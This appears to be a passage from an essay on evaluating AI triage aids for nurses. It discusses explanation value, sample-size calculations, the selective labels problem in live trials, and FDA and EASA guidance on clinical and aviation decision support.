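If every patient's record is unique, a computer can match each one to its right answer and produce a perfect but meaningless benchmark. Researchers can avoid this by grouping similar patients, working out the best choice for each group from part of the data, and testing those choices on the rest. This tends to underestimate what an ideal decision-maker could do, so it's sensible to report both figures as a range.

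The ideal decision-maker also needs no time to think, so nurses with 30 seconds will probably fall further below its score of 89 than nurses with 120, even if they use every second well. The shortfall therefore doesn't measure carelessness, but comparing it across the six groups still shows the effects of the deadline and the explanation.

### Whether an explanation could help at all

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, extend this approach to explanations. They prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has the case information and the AI's recommendation. The software computes the explanation from those two things, so it can't add any information about the patient. An explanation can only help people who haven't made full use of the information they already have.

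A hurried nurse leaves more information unused than one with plenty of time, so she has more to gain from an explanation if she can read it in time. The proof also assumes that she can see everything the model uses. If the model uses old hospital records that she has no time to open, an explanation that mentions a heart attack last year gives her new information.

Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first. If their decisions already reflect most of the useful information in a case, no explanation can improve those decisions much. The researchers call the remaining room for improvement the explanation's potential human-complementary value. The explanation's behavioural value is how much people's decisions actually improve when they get it, and this is negative if their decisions get worse.

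The method has been applied to two earlier experiments. People judging whether product reviews were positive or negative had little to gain from explanations, which changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake had much more to gain, and their accuracy rose by 10 points when the words that influenced the AI were highlighted and by 8 when they were shown similar reviews.

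Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points. The confidence intervals for the real and random highlights overlap, which means much of the benefit may have come from something other than which words were highlighted, such as making people reread the text. The Vienna researchers used random explanations for a similar reason. A hospital that found a benefit from its expensive version could check whether the content matters by testing a few more nurses, in simulation only, with explanations taken from other patients.

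Guo and colleagues also disagree with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to let people verify the AI's answer. A warning that the AI is unreliable doesn't let a nurse verify its answer, but it might make her pay more attention to what she can see for herself. This seems right, and a warning takes only about a second to read. The two views predict different results under a deadline, so an experiment could test them by adding a group that sees only the AI's level of confidence.

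### How many decisions to collect

The number of decisions needed to compare two percentages, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

decisions per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

To detect a rise from 65% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,375 per group. Spangler and colleagues planned for about 1,500 situations in total, which they said would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65.3% to 70.3%. By this formula, they had only about a 55% chance and needed about 1,370 situations in each group. The trial would have been too small even if it had reached its target.

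The formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same nurse tend to be alike. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per nurse and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between nurses. With 40 decisions each and *ρ* = 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. Each group then needs about 4,060 decisions from 102 nurses, for a total of 612 nurses across all six groups.

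Few hospitals could recruit that many nurses. The first session reduces the number needed, because researchers can use it to adjust for how well each nurse performed without advice. If the adjustment removed all the differences between nurses, 35 per group would be enough, or 210 in total. The real number would fall between the two totals. Adding patients also helps, since a result from 40 patients with 8 mistakes may depend on which mistakes were included.

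Testing whether the explanation's gain depends on the deadline requires the most decisions. Comparing two groups at one deadline takes 1,375 independent decisions in each group, or 2,750 in total. Testing whether the gain differs by five points between the deadlines takes about 2,750 decisions in each of four groups, or 11,000 in total, because each group adds its own random error. If the gains differ by only 2.5 points, the total rises to about 44,000.

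Scoring decisions on right and wrong advice separately can reduce the number of decisions a study needs. In the invented results, the explanation raised overall accuracy from 82% to 84%, and detecting that would take about 5,500 decisions per group. But it raised accuracy on wrong advice from 30% to 45%, and detecting that takes only about 160 decisions on wrong advice per group. A group reaches that number after 800 decisions if 20% of the advice is wrong, but would need 8,000 if 2% is wrong. Reaching it sooner is the best reason to add extra mistakes in a simulation.

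### From silent running to a live trial

Researchers can't deliberately give a nurse wrong advice about a real patient. They can find out what mistakes the aid makes, and when and how often it makes them, by running it silently, so that it produces a recommendation for every patient but nobody at the desk sees it. The Swedish dispatch system did this for the situations without a marker, calculating and storing the risk scores without showing them. Researchers can use the simulation to see how nurses respond when the aid is wrong.

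If the aid does well in both, the next step is a live trial in which a computer randomly decides whether to show the aid's advice. The aid's mistakes in this trial all occur naturally. Researchers can limit the risk by starting with less urgent patients, as Spangler and colleagues did, and by having an independent committee watch for harm. They can't impose deadlines, but they can record how many patients are waiting and compare busy periods with quiet ones. This comparison can't replace the deadlines in the simulation, because busy periods also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

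When a nurse in a live trial sends someone straight to a doctor, nobody finds out whether that person would have been fine in the waiting room. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and trials with simulated patients don't have it. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced it when studying bail decisions, because once a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it.

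Random assignment provides a way around it. Suppose that researchers follow 1,000 patients without advice and 1,000 with it.

| | No advice | Advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited and were fine | 660 | 690 | +30 |
| Waited and deteriorated | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Went straight to a doctor | 300 | 280 | −20 |

The 40 patients who deteriorated without advice and the 30 who deteriorated with it are missed urgent cases. The researchers can't count the false alarms in either group, because they can't tell which of the 300 and 280 patients who went straight to a doctor could have waited. But because the computer assigned patients at random, about the same number in each group would have been fine if they had waited. If 30 more of them waited in the group with advice, 30 fewer must have gone to a doctor unnecessarily. Advice therefore prevented 10 missed cases and 30 false alarms.

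The same data give only a range for how well the aid would do without a nurse. When a nurse sends in someone whom the aid would have left waiting, nobody knows whether the nurse or the aid was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst cases, and the range can still be narrow enough to be useful. In their trial, judges agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and 75.5% when they did, but seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily.

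The method assumes that advice affects patients only through the nurse's decision, which may be false in an emergency department. If nurses decide faster with advice, patients sent straight to a doctor get there sooner, and those who wait may get a nurse's attention sooner. The method also assumes that advice about one patient doesn't affect another. That assumption fails when the first patient takes the last free bed. Switching the advice on and off for whole shifts would reduce the second problem but require more shifts. It wouldn't solve the first, so researchers should report waiting times alongside the errors.

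### What official guidance asks for

An international group of researchers published DECIDE-AI in 2022 as a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support. Under it, researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations, what errors occurred and how users changed with practice. It is a guide to reporting, not to choosing comparison groups, so a study could follow it closely without showing that decisions improved. Agreement rates would be far more informative if researchers reported them separately for right and wrong advice.

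In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which clinical software to regulate as a medical device. One condition for avoiding this regulation is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. In its current, nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for the review. The triage aid would therefore probably count as a device, however well it explained its recommendations.

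The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, citing a 2004 conference paper. Later experiments only partly support this. Deadlines increased reliance in the alien and tumour-cell experiments but not in the luggage study with 45 novices. But the agency's main point, about the time needed for a review, doesn't depend on this claim.

In the guidance's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from ordinary records may escape enforcement, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. According to the law firm Covington's commentary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still hasn't specified when a decision counts as time-critical. The triage experiment could supply evidence on this if researchers tracked nurses' eye movements and counted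 how many nurses finished comparing the explanation with the patient's readings before the time limit.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes timing in its definition of explainability. Under that definition, as quoted by Fennedy and colleagues, people should get information about how an AI produces its results "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". In a paper for a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA adds that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

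EASA is still turning its guidance into rules. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to cover specific areas of aviation (Aviacionaldia, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). It also consulted until August 2026 on new guidance that extends to advanced automation, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

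"Appropriate timing" will differ between a pilot with a failed engine and a controller planning ten minutes ahead, but researchers can test it for each task. In triage, they could show the explanation while the ambulance is on its way, together with the recommendation, or only after the nurse has decided. Nurses who see it before the ambulance arrives might do much of their checking in advance, as the airline pilots with continuous support did.
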